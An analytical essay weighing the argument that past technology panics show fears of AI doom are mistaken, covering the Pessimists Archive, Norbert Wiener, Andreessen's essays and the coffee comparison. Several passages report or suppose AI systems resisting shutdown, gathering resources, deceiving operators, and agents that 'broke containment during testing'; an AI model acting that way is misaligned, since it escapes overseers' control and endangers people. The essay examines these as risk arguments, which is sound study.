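# The past-technology-panic argument against AI doom

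## The argument and the Pessimists Archive

The past-panic argument is that fear of artificial intelligence is probably mistaken because earlier fears of new technologies were mistaken. Nineteenth-century doctors warned that novels could drive women insane and that bicycles could displace the uterus, as the journalist Jason Feifer (2018) recounts in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*. Nobody worries about either now, and people who use the argument expect warnings about AI to prove mistaken too.

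AI doom means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Critics often call the fear of it a moral panic, a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat. That label assumes the threat is small, so critics need a reason to think so, and the one they give most often is the history of earlier panics. Many of these critics are techno-optimists, who hold that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that societies should rarely hold it back. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that goes further and wants developers to build AI and other technology as fast as possible. A person can accept the past-panic argument without being a techno-optimist or supporting e/acc.

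Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. New technologies have regularly met with warnings of grave harm.
2. Most of those warnings were wrong.
3. AI is a new technology, and the warning of AI doom is one more such warning.
4. Therefore the warning of AI doom is probably wrong.

*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument in nearly the same way but draws the weaker conclusion that people probably overestimate the risks of AI. The difference matters because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% when the true figure is 5% has overestimated it badly, but a 5% chance would still be terrible news.

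### Three versions

People who appeal to past panics often make quite different arguments. The simplest, the argument from resemblance, is that this fear looks like an old one that was wrong. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used it in the 2023 Munk Debate on AI. His opponent Yoshua Bengio had said that AI was unprecedented because it could design and produce improved copies of itself. According to *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, LeCun answered that people had made that very argument about computers fifty years earlier. If they had, and if it misled them, Bengio needs to explain what has changed since the 1970s before anyone should trust the argument today. Once he does, the resemblance alone can't settle the debate, which has to turn to whether his explanation is any good.

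The argument from the track record is more ambitious. Feifer writes that the impact of innovations is "almost never as bad as predicted". This is a claim about a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Here the reference class is past technology fears. Only this version of the argument could support the conclusion that AI doom is *probably* a mistaken fear. To do so, it needs a count of the warnings that failed and the warnings that came true, and some reason to think that AI belongs with the cases counted. Even then, the base rate is a starting estimate that should be adjusted for evidence about AI itself. It also doesn't settle what to do. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that was minor or did not exist, while a missed warning is a real danger that people ignored or acted on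 too late. Even if nineteen alarms in twenty are false, whether to ignore the next one depends on how much harm the real danger would do.

Feifer has also applied the idea to periods of history. He told Boulder Weekly's *‘Build For Tomorrow’* that modern human behaviour began 50,000 years ago, and that it is "statistically unlikely" that the short period we live in is the one in which everything changes. This inference would be fair if change had been spread evenly over those 50,000 years, but it was not. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) points out that for some 99 percent of the history of settled societies, each generation lived much as the one before had. Our own time is therefore already an exception, regardless of AI.

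The third version holds that people habitually react to new technology with alarm, so their alarm isn't evidence of danger. Louis Anslow, who founded the Pessimists Archive, calls techno-pessimism a "psychological fallacy" in an interview in Faster, Please!'s *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*. Feifer gives three causes for the habit. People expect an invention to replace existing things, when it is usually used alongside them. They mistake a change in something's form, such as texting instead of calling, for its loss. And people in established trades protect their business. Drivers of horse-drawn cabs in England, who did well in the rain, mocked the first umbrellas there as effeminate.

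By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability of an alarm if the danger is real, divided by the probability of an alarm if it is not. If people raise the alarm at every new technology, dangerous or harmless, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. So the habit version can remove a reason for worry, but it cannot make danger less likely than it seemed before the alarm. It also doesn't affect any argument for AI doom that doesn't rest on how many people are afraid. A commenter on *The Technology Bucket Error*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes roughly this position, saying that a large share of people, perhaps most, have a pessimistic bias about new technology, but that one must still judge AI on its own details.

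### The Pessimists Archive

Much of the material for all three versions comes from the Pessimists Archive, which began as a Twitter feed where Anslow, a writer and technologist, posted newspaper clippings about inventions that had once frightened people. Feifer, the editor-in-chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, found the feed in 2016 and contacted Anslow, and the two developed a podcast with Feifer as host. By March 2019 it had covered 16 topics, from the Walkman to chain stores, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *Pessimists Archive* (2019), a feature on the show. An episode on coffee supplied a comparison that later became a favourite in arguments about AI. Feifer later renamed the podcast Build For Tomorrow because he thought an optimistic show needed an optimistic name. Build For Tomorrow's *Did Pessimists Archive Change Its Name?* said the social media feeds would keep the old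 one. Anslow also writes a newsletter, started in December 2020, whose subjects include the campaigns against beepers and manufactured ice. In October 2026 Pessimists Archive ran a piece on the quarrel among mathematicians over a 1976 computer proof.

According to its About page, Pessimists Archive aims to educate people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics". It describes looking back at old fears as the best antidote to new ones, and as the only way to debate emerging technologies constructively, without moral panic or "incumbent protectionism". The project is openly advocacy as well as history. Its About page thanks organisations that support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", showing their logos but not naming them in the text. The Koch network has publicised the podcast through the Charles Koch Foundation's feature and through TechFreedom's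 *Seeing the Silver Lining in the Current Techlash* (2019), a podcast episode with the Charles Koch Institute's director of technology policy that recommends the show to listeners. Neither establishes that a Koch organisation is among the project's supporters.

The Archive has well-known admirers. On 11 May 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker tweeted that it was "invaluable in putting today's tech moral panics in historical perspective". Pessimists Archive still displays the quote, next to praise from the investor Marc Andreessen's essay on AI. Pinker was writing about technology in general, but the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2023) applied the collection to AI doom. On 4 November of that year he called it a "great website" that documents alarm over beneficial innovations such as electricity and elevators, and wondered whether statements about AI and human extinction would appear there too once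 the current alarm had died down.

### Norbert Wiener's warnings

Anslow sees the long history of AI alarm as a reason to doubt it. He told Faster, Please! that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote against thinking machines in 1863, and that "AI doomers" who admire Butler's foresight fail to notice "just how old this line of thinking is". He developed the point in *The Original AI Doomer*, which Pessimists Archive published on 3 June 2023. The article is about Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

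According to the article, *The New York Times* asked Wiener in 1949 for an essay on the coming machine age and turned down two drafts. In the surviving draft, he warned that machines would do what people asked for instead of what they ought to have asked for, and he predicted factories almost without workers and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". Ten years later, newspapers covered his lecture on the dangers of automation. Freethink's reprint of the article, *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, includes a clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another in which IBM experts deny that electronic brains would take over the world. One of those experts, Arthur Samuel, replied that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. The article ends by saying that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true, and adds ironically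 that this time it is different, like last time.

The published lecture contains more of an argument than this suggests. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, begins by rejecting the idea behind Samuel's retort. His evidence is IBM's checkers program, which Samuel himself wrote. The program recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position according to which weights went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener then argues that a machine may act so much faster than its operators can think that they understand what it is doing only when it has finished, and by then the power to switch it off is worth little. So they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He imagines a bottle factory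 programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles it can't sell, and a military machine trained on war games, which wins on points but sacrifices the nation. Butler had not been proved right by 1960, but Wiener says this did not reassure him, because the machines Butler knew had only power, and the new ones had some capacity for thinking and communication.

The Archive's argument is strongest on factories, since mass unemployment of the kind Wiener feared in 1949 had not arrived by 2023. But his warning about machines taking control was conditional and had no date. He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer" if machines operate at a higher and higher level. When an interviewer asked him in early 1964 whether machines might learn more than man, he replied, "Certainly not now and certainly not for a long time, if ever," in a passage reprinted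 in Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener's Magazines*. Someone who believed this would have expected the next sixty years to pass without a machine takeover, so the Archive cannot count the warning as a failure. One reader made the same objection in the comments on the Archive's newsletter, saying that without a date it is hard to tell a wrong prediction from one about something still in the future. This is also a weakness in Wiener's warning, since a warning that no passage of time can refute is a poor guide to when to act.

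Another reader claimed that the long history of the worry, if anything, suggests that it is well grounded. But the age of a warning doesn't show whether it is true. Age would count against AI doom only if it showed that people voice the fear regardless of what machines can do, which is the habit version of the argument again. Butler is some evidence for that, since he worried about thinking machines when there were none. Wiener is much weaker evidence, since he tied his fear to a particular program and mechanism. Pinker, less charitably, counts Wiener's 1950 book as an early example of "tech prophecy", meaning dark warnings of payback for the decadence of one's contemporaries. The book may have that tone in places, but its tone doesn't answer the point about speed and purpose.

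Wiener is also an awkward fit for the collection because he had helped to found the field he was warning about. Many of the collection's other characters knew little about the invention they attacked or stood to lose money by it. Feifer's favourite is a hat seller who proposed in 1896 that the law should make every cyclist buy two felt hats a year. Credentials don't guarantee that a warning is right, since the physicians who warned women off bicycles had them too. Anslow himself calls Wiener a pioneer, and much of the article's force comes from the suggestion that even a real expert can raise a false alarm, but Wiener supports that suggestion only if his alarm was false.

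### What a collection of clippings can show

The Archive does show that fears of new technology recur, that they often take similar forms, and that confident people in respectable positions have had some very silly fears. Anyone who has read about the cab drivers and the umbrella will be quicker to ask who gains from an alarm today. These benefits give some support to the resemblance and habit versions of the argument.

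The collection cannot show how often fears about technology prove wrong, which the track-record version of the argument needs. Feifer told the Charles Koch Foundation that his ground rule was to cover only things that are now "totally settled", so thoroughly that nobody remembers anyone objecting to them. He had to be talked into an episode on vaccination, because people still fight about it, and he conceded that some fears about television are still being tested. The rule excludes every fear that came true and every fear whose outcome is still open. Feifer concluded from the remaining cases that "if they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too".

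Suppose that newspapers have printed 1,000 warnings about new technologies and that an archivist picks 50 that look ridiculous today. The archivist could find 50 whether 900 of the warnings were wrong or only 100, and a visitor would see exactly the same clippings. Every warning in the archive is wrong in both cases because the archivist picks only wrong ones, so the archive can't show how often such warnings are wrong. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* names this error in its title. Airships for mass transport, some pesticides and certain food additives really were dangerous, so they never appear in lists of things that people foolishly feared. Ng's question about AI and extinction involves the same selection, because warnings of extinction will join the archive if they are wrong, but nobody will be alive to collect them if they are right.

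Failed warnings are also hard to count because people disagree about which ones failed. Feifer's examples include a Princeton dean of the 1920s who complained that cars were eroding moral standards by letting young people drive off unchaperoned. An essay in Quillette concludes that moralists who feared cars would make dating and casual sex easier were right about the effect, and wrong only in thinking a good society could not survive it. The essay also counts the Luddites as successful forecasters, since they expected machinery to replace their skilled craft with factory drudgery. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues that many of the standard examples were correct predictions too, including the fear that television would damage people's ability to read complex works. Whether a clipping counts as a false alarm may therefore depend on whether one judges the prediction or the disapproval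 that came with it.

Quillette's own alternative is not much better. The essay claims that history can't teach us anything about new technology, but then argues for scepticism on the ground that 90 percent of startups and 95 percent of new consumer products fail. That is also an appeal to a track record, and it concerns only commercial failure. The essay also imagines an "Optimists' Archive" of rosy predictions. Łukasik's *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026) is close to this, as it collects historical press items that promoted new technologies as remedies for major social and political problems. A techno-optimist would rightly object if someone picked out the disappointed hopes in such a collection and inferred that hopes for AI are probably empty. The same objection applies to inferring from a collection of unrealised fears that fears about AI are probably unfounded.

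A better defence of the track record appears in a comment under *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*. The commenter points out that fire and engines were not safe at first. Engines caught fire many times, and engineers learned from the accidents and added firewalls and suppression systems. On this view, the record shows that people are good at fixing dangerous inventions, and selection is less of a problem because the dangers were real and the warnings reasonable. The post's author replied that this assumes AI is a technology people can improve by trial and error. The commenter had already largely conceded this, saying that the worst outcome with fire was that "you burn down Chicago" and the survivors could rebuild with better precautions, whereas AI doom by definition leaves nobody able to rebuild.

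## Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and the accelerationists

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, makes more ambitious use of the Archive's clippings than any of its other admirers. He co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The essay appeared on 6 June 2023. A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington and Brussels, and people caught up in it were demanding new laws. He felt he couldn't let that continue.

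Andreessen begins by writing that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and he names electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. For evidence he refers readers to the Archive, which he says makes the pattern "vividly clear". He also links to its article on Norbert Wiener, then three days old, to show that even panic about AI is not new. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a moral panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". But he objects that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate, which makes the serious ones harder to deal with.

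The concession is correct, but it makes the history very weak evidence about AI, because if people raise alarms about harmful and harmless inventions alike, their alarm about AI doesn't show which kind it is. A reader could accept everything Andreessen says about radio and still put the chance of AI doom at 20%. Andreessen also names none of the technologies that turned out badly. Alan Jacobs, who published critical annotations of Andreessen's text, asked for that list. He also asked whether anyone had ever predicted such outcomes correctly and, if so, where those people were in the Archive.

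Some readers passed over the concession. The Daily Maverick guest essay *We're not all going to die* calls Andreessen's view "refreshing and convincing" and goes straight on to the Archive's clippings about typewriters, radio and air travel.

Andreessen's own experience suggests some caution here. He told Stratechery that early in the COVID-19 outbreak his firm put up signs forbidding handshakes, and that news outlets responded by calling the firm xenophobic. He tells the story as an example of hysteria, which it is, but people also dismissed an alarm about a real disease because of what they thought of those raising it.

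### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen next asks who gains from alarm about AI, using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 Yandle observed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them to shut down their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists made the public case, so politicians could help the bootleggers without mentioning them. Yandle thought many lasting regulations had both kinds of support.

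In Andreessen's version, which uses Prohibition as the example, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely believe it threatens human existence, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew larger. A speaker on a 2024 a16z podcast, according to a transcript on Podchaser, accused Google and Microsoft of invoking safety to get the government to stop open AI development.

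Even if this account of how regulations come about is entirely accurate, AI could still be dangerous. Andreessen seems to recognise this when he writes that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right.

Andreessen has a large financial interest of his own. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported on the day the essay came out that AI was core to many of the startups he had invested in. The podcaster Harry Stebbings, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, says Andreessen's firm manages over $90 billion. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, which is not a small competitor in need of protection. When Ben Thompson of Stratechery raised the cynical reading of the essay in an interview, Andreessen replied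 that the technology industry has an obligation to explain what it is doing.

People who warn about AI have interests too. An AI company may gain from rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and warning that its product could end the world also advertises the product's power. Andreessen quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Safety researchers would lose funding if everyone decided the danger was imaginary.

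But people often choose their work because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to take a job in AI safety, and someone who thinks it will save the world is more likely to invest in it, so a match between a person's income and opinions is weak evidence that the income came first. Motive matters most when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something, and much less when they can check every step of the argument themselves. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a view of AI, it would be enough to dismiss Andreessen's essay as well as the warnings. He agrees in principle that it isn't sufficient to "impugn their motives" when people warn about AI, and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. A few paragraphs later he returns to motives and compares people worried about AI risk to an apocalypse cult, but in between he gives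 two arguments that deserve attention.

### Whether something that is not alive can have goals

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that AI is math and code that people build, own and control. It "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive, and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

As stated, this argument assumes that only living things have goals, which is false in the sense relevant to danger. A chess program is not alive, but it steers towards checkmate, and if its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. We can predict that it will take an undefended queen without settling whether it wants to win. In a note in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, the host describes talk of goals as a convenient human gloss on the idea that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and critics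 of AI need no stronger notion of goals than that.

He gave Stratechery a better version of the argument. Living things are "wired for combat", he said, because they come from four billion years of evolution, which works through conflict. People design machines as tools, and a machine has only what its designers put into it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would crave territory or status as a warlord does. But an AI could do harm without such a craving, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory that ruins its owner, and the best-known case for AI doom doesn't assume one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Andreessen says he has read, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, because both help it reach that goal.

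Bostrom's example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. It illustrates his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Andreessen finds this absurd. He says that a machine clever enough to defeat every human safeguard would not be so stupid as to think only paperclips matter, and that chatbots can already discuss moral questions well. Thompson replied that Andreessen was relying on the same kind of separation, since he expected machines to become more intelligent than humans without acquiring any will. Andreessen answered by comparing the thesis to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. He needs intelligence to come without goals when he dismisses killer AI, but to bring sensible goals with it when he dismisses the paperclip machine. The chatbots' skill at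 moral argument doesn't help much either, since someone may be able to discuss ethics well without behaving ethically.

Replies published in 2023 criticized the same passage. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* a week after the essay. He objected that nobody completely controls every system they build, and that a programmer like Andreessen should know this. The history of computing supports him. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines, even though it was code built by a person and wasn't alive. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* suggested that Andreessen's sentence about goals could win a prize for packing in questionable assumptions. Point Nine is also a venture investor, so not everyone with money in technology shares his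 view.

The claim has become harder to defend. By 2026, developers were selling AI agents that work towards an objective for hours, choose intermediate steps that nobody specified, and try another route when one fails. Some have also got past limits their developers set. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers the public conversation about AI in September 2026 absurd and irresponsible, but even he refers to OpenAI agents that "broke containment during testing". Such behaviour is hard to describe without the word "goal" or an equivalent. On the podcast of Andreessen's own firm, Emmett Shear argued that treating a future general AI as a tool could be catastrophic (a16z, *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, 2025).

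The fact that AI is code doesn't rule out the danger that it will kill everyone, but none of this shows that it will. An agent that escapes a test while pursuing a task someone gave it is still far from able to defeat humanity, and its goal may still be the one its users wanted.

Of the five risks Andreessen considers, he rejects four and accepts the last, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. This risk does not depend on the AI being alive or having goals. He proposes countering it with existing laws and with AI used for defence. That may be enough for fraud, but if a future system could help a small group design a lethal epidemic, the defence would have to work every time.

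### Whether the warning is testable

His second argument is that the warning is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the usual answer is that nobody can prove catastrophe won't happen.

This objection has some merit, since many warnings of doom, like Wiener's, include no date. But the prediction that AI will *not* destroy the world is just as hard to test, because only a catastrophe could refute it. When Thompson asked Andreessen for the testable hypothesis behind his own position, Andreessen responded by asking whether existing systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. They weren't, but most people who fear AI doom expect it from much more capable systems, so both sides would have predicted that no AI system would be doing this in June 2023.

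Researchers can, however, test many of the steps on the way to doom. They can check whether a system finds ways to score well that its designers didn't intend, deceives its operators, or interferes with attempts to shut it down. No single experiment gives the probability of extinction, but consistently reassuring results should lower a reasonable person's estimate, and bad ones should raise it. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war also rest on indirect evidence, because nobody can run a nuclear war as an experiment.

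Andreessen eventually said he would change his mind if an AI woke up one day and began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do". His examples were an AI that builds its own chip plants or fusion generator, and one that hires a hitman to kill him. The last was a joke, but the others would come very late as warning signs. Thompson asked whether the idea was that people could then pull the plug. They might be unable to shut down an AI with its own power supply, and Wiener had made a similar point about speed in 1960. Andreessen's general description sets a lower bar than his examples, and agents that break out of tests come closer to meeting it than anything available in 2023. Andreessen could reply that such an agent hasn't "decided" anything. The dispute would then return to whether software can have goals, which no experiment on the danger would settle.

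Another reply to the charge of untestability is that people who fear AI have made many testable predictions and have done well. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts experts who for years called AI a hoax or a bubble with a small group whose wild-sounding forecasts kept coming true. This is good evidence that the small group understands how AI develops, but weaker evidence about extinction, since a person can be right about how fast a technology will improve and wrong about what it will do. Andreessen also isn't one of the experts Bregman says were wrong, since in 2023 he expected AI to be at least as important as electricity, and probably more so.

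Andreessen's high expectations are a problem for the historical argument. If AI will bring greater benefits than electricity did, it is odd to assume that its dangers will be no greater than those of electric lighting. When Thompson pressed him on this, Andreessen said he expected the benefits to arrive one step at a time, with engineers finding and fixing problems as they went. This repeats the trial-and-error defence of the track record, which works only if early failures are small enough to learn from.

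### From the essay to the manifesto and e/acc

Andreessen published a second long piece, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023, with much less about past panics than the first. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes most of it as an account of his faith in technology and his dislike of regulation, and quotes his belief that AI can save lives "if we let it". The political scientist Henry Farrell, quoted in Jabberwocking's *Progress is good*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" and called the text an "apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress".

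In June Andreessen complained that panic gets in the way of dealing with serious concerns. In October he listed risk management and tech ethics among the enemies of progress, although both are ways to address such concerns calmly. A commentary in Fortune (2023) by a self-described techno-optimist objected that progress without them would make for a "terrifying and possibly terminal ride".

One could defend the manifesto's bluntness on political grounds. Perhaps governments can't restrict one dangerous technology without restricting others, so any campaign against AI also slows medicine and energy. That would give techno-optimists a reason to keep quiet about AI doom, but not a reason to think the danger is small.

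The manifesto also makes a historical claim, that more technology can solve any material problem. *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, on downes.ca, replies that the techno-optimists of the 1990s promised technology would solve environmental problems, yet the trends are bad or worse, apart from some recent progress in clean energy. A list of unfulfilled promises like this has the same limits as a list of fears that never came true.

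Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of people to read, starting with the Twitter accounts of two e/acc founders and the Pessimists Archive. The two projects differ, though. The founders of e/acc, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, set out their principles in newsletter posts in 2022 and based their case on physics. They argued that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, and that life, markets and technology all grow out of this tendency. They concluded that nobody can stop the acceleration, so people should embrace it.

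This argument doesn't depend on past panics. Its supporters could grant that half the warnings in the Archive came true without weakening their theory. The theory has a different gap, since a process can be unstoppable and still be bad for the people it affects, as ageing is. It also gives little reason for comfort about AI doom. The founders professed no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, and a future in which machines replace humanity and keep expanding would fit their theory. Supporters of e/acc do mock AI fears as one more panic, but they added that to the founding case. Andreessen combines the two in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), where he discusses e/acc's thermodynamic roots alongside the cycles of optimism and fear that surround new technologies.

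### Looms, jobs and the later interviews

Andreessen's history is much more useful on employment. His 2023 essay follows the fear of mass unemployment from the mechanical loom, which the Luddites attacked, to the alarms over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. By late 2019, he says, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He explains that machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new work. These past cases are relevant to AI because the same mechanism may be operating in all of them, whereas no comparable mechanism links the harmlessness of radio to the harmlessness of AI.

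Even so, the history doesn't settle the question of jobs. Jacobs remarked in his notes that few loom-tenders are left, and that new jobs may be less satisfying than the old ones. More importantly, the displaced weavers' descendants could do things that looms couldn't. If AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones more cheaply than people, extra demand might create work for machines and leave people with little to sell. Andreessen says that if AI replaced all existing labour, the cycle would repeat, with job and wage growth rising even higher, but he doesn't explain why employers would hire people for the new work.

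Andreessen has kept to this position. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he argues that AI is better understood as adding to human thinking than as replacing workers, and that its long-term effects will be overwhelmingly positive despite growing public fear of automation. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) discusses what might hold back the benefits, and Andreessen puts much of the blame on regulation and other policy choices.

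Andreessen makes a newer argument in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He says the world is messy and has eight billion people in it, so change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect. This is a sensible point about how quickly offices and hospitals will adopt AI. It is a weaker answer to the fear of losing control, since an AI system could do great damage long before most of the world had found a use for it.

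The same interview covers earlier AI booms, several of which ended in disappointment and years of reduced funding. Andreessen rejects the argument that the present boom will therefore fail too. Latent Space's episode notes list segments on why this boom is not like 2016 and on what is different now, followed by one on advances in reasoning, coding and agents. He is right that a poor track record can stop being a good guide once the technology has changed. But people who fear AI doom say the same about the record of past panics, and they can point to the same advances.

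## The comparisons with coffee and with failed doomsday forecasts

On 31 December 2023, the technology writer Daniel Jeffries compared resistance to AI with past resistance to coffee in a thread on X. He wrote that kings and queens had seen coffeehouses as breeding grounds for revolution, but that coffee turned out to be safe. According to algon33, Yann LeCun has also compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee. The coffee scares are well documented, and some were less foolish than the comparison requires.

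### What people feared about coffee

Feifer told much of the story in his podcast. In 1511 Khair Beg, the governor of Mecca, was upset that coffee drinkers were writing satirical verses about him. He persuaded religious scholars that coffee was a forbidden drug, like alcohol, and banned the coffeehouses. His superior, the sultan in Cairo, drank coffee and quickly reversed the ban.

The best-known English ban was just as short. In December 1675 Charles II issued *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, complaining that tradesmen wasted their time in coffee-houses and that "idle and disaffected persons" met there and spread scandalous reports. He ordered them to close in January. The owners, who stood to lose a lot of money, objected strongly, and some people doubted that the king had the legal power. About ten days after the first proclamation, he issued a second that postponed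 the closure until 24 June, and nobody ever enforced it, as Marshall (2016) records in *London Coffe Houses*. The king was still worried, and within days he issued *A Proclamation for the better Discovery of Seditious Libellers*, which targeted the people who wrote and printed the scandalous reports.

While these rulers feared what people said over coffee, doctors and rival merchants feared the drink itself, or claimed to, and they were largely wrong. A French physician said that coffee dried up the cerebrospinal fluid and led to paralysis and impotence. John Harvey Kellogg, known for breakfast cereal, linked coffee to insanity, and C. W. Post, who sold a coffee substitute, claimed in advertisements that people had lost their eyesight from drinking coffee.

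The health fears returned, this time with scientific support. By the 1980s researchers had associated coffee with over 100 diseases and disorders, and the share of Americans who drank it fell from 58% in 1977 to 50% in 1988. But many of the studies didn't account for the fact that coffee drinkers also smoked more and drank more alcohol. Once researchers did, coffee looked harmless for most people and perhaps beneficial. Feifer relies here on Peter Martin, a psychiatrist who founded an institute for coffee research after the coffee industry approached him, so his view should be treated with some caution, though his general conclusion is now the usual one. Better research on coffee settled the question, which a list of earlier scares about other drinks could not have done.

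The political fear was partly right, and even Feifer grants that "paranoid government officials may have actually been onto something". Charles II allowed only one licensed newspaper, which printed almost no domestic news, so writers composed handwritten newsletters in coffeehouses and passed them around there. His brother James II also tried to ban the coffeehouses, failed, and lost his throne in the revolution of 1688. A century later, Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before the storming of the Bastille. Coffeehouses didn't cause these revolutions by themselves, but they helped people organise against kings.

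The coffee scare looks silly now partly because most people today are glad the kings lost and don't share the interests of those who were afraid, such as Charles. If AI doom came about, there would be no later generation of free people to conclude that it had been for the best.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In 2024, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, began his reply to the coffee comparison with a parody in which someone once wrongly believed that halibut weren't fish, and therefore AI is a kind of fish. Nobody would accept this argument, and he couldn't see why the same inference should be more convincing when the example is coffee. One fear that didn't come true shows only the already familiar fact that some fears don't.

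Alexander then considered a more charitable reading. The example may be meant to remind people how often they worry about nothing, by recalling other scares such as the one over violent video games. But people have also worried too little about real dangers, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Anyone who wants to use the false alarms as a rule of thumb has to show that they are more common than missed warnings. Alexander thought that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible. Appeals to human bias have the same problem, because people may be biased both towards panic and towards ignoring whatever is frightening or expensive to fix.

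His examples are an even bigger problem for Jeffries than he pointed out. People did warn about tobacco and leaded petrol, and someone listing foolish old fears in 1930 could have included both warnings. James I of England published an attack on smoking in 1604 that called it dangerous to the lungs, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public.

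Alexander also admitted that his own side argues this way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often notes that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could produce it. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. On reflection, he found it hard to say why it was better than the coffee argument, since it also draws a conclusion about AI from one mistaken prediction. Rutherford's example can refute someone who claims absolute certainty, but few people do. Jeffries's coffee example is similarly limited, since it refutes only those who think every alarm is justified.

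### How much an alarm should change the estimate

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 2,000 new technologies, or 5%, are dangerous. If people raise the alarm about all 2,000, the chance that a technology is dangerous, given an alarm, is still 5%.

Now suppose that people raise the alarm at 90% of the dangerous technologies and 45% of the harmless ones. They will raise 90 justified alarms and 855 false ones. Of the 945 technologies that caused alarm, 90 are dangerous, so an alarm raises the probability of danger to about 9.5%. More than nine in ten alarms are false in this example, yet an alarm still nearly doubles the probability of danger. Alarms can therefore be useful evidence even when most of them are false.

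An alarm would be reassuring only if people raised alarms more often over harmless technologies than over dangerous ones. That could happen, since people may fear whatever is new and conspicuous and overlook harms that build up slowly. If they raised the alarm at 30% of dangerous technologies and 60% of harmless ones, an alarm would lower the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.6%. But someone would have to show that people behave this way, and they can't do that with the story of coffee.

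A defender of Jeffries can accept this arithmetic and still ask where the 5% came from. If thousands of technologies have arrived and almost none did terrible harm, we should start with a low probability that the next one will. If alarm only doubles that probability, it is still low. I think the better users of the argument have this in mind, and Alexander's halibut example doesn't address it.

It does change which historical evidence matters, however. The starting probability depends on how often technologies turned out to be dangerous, not on how often people wrongly feared them, so coffee would count as one harmless novelty even if nobody had ever objected to it. The reply also needs a reference class that AI belongs to. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made this point to Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca.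 He agreed that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but said that those technologies also include nuclear weapons, which governments treat very differently from the internet.

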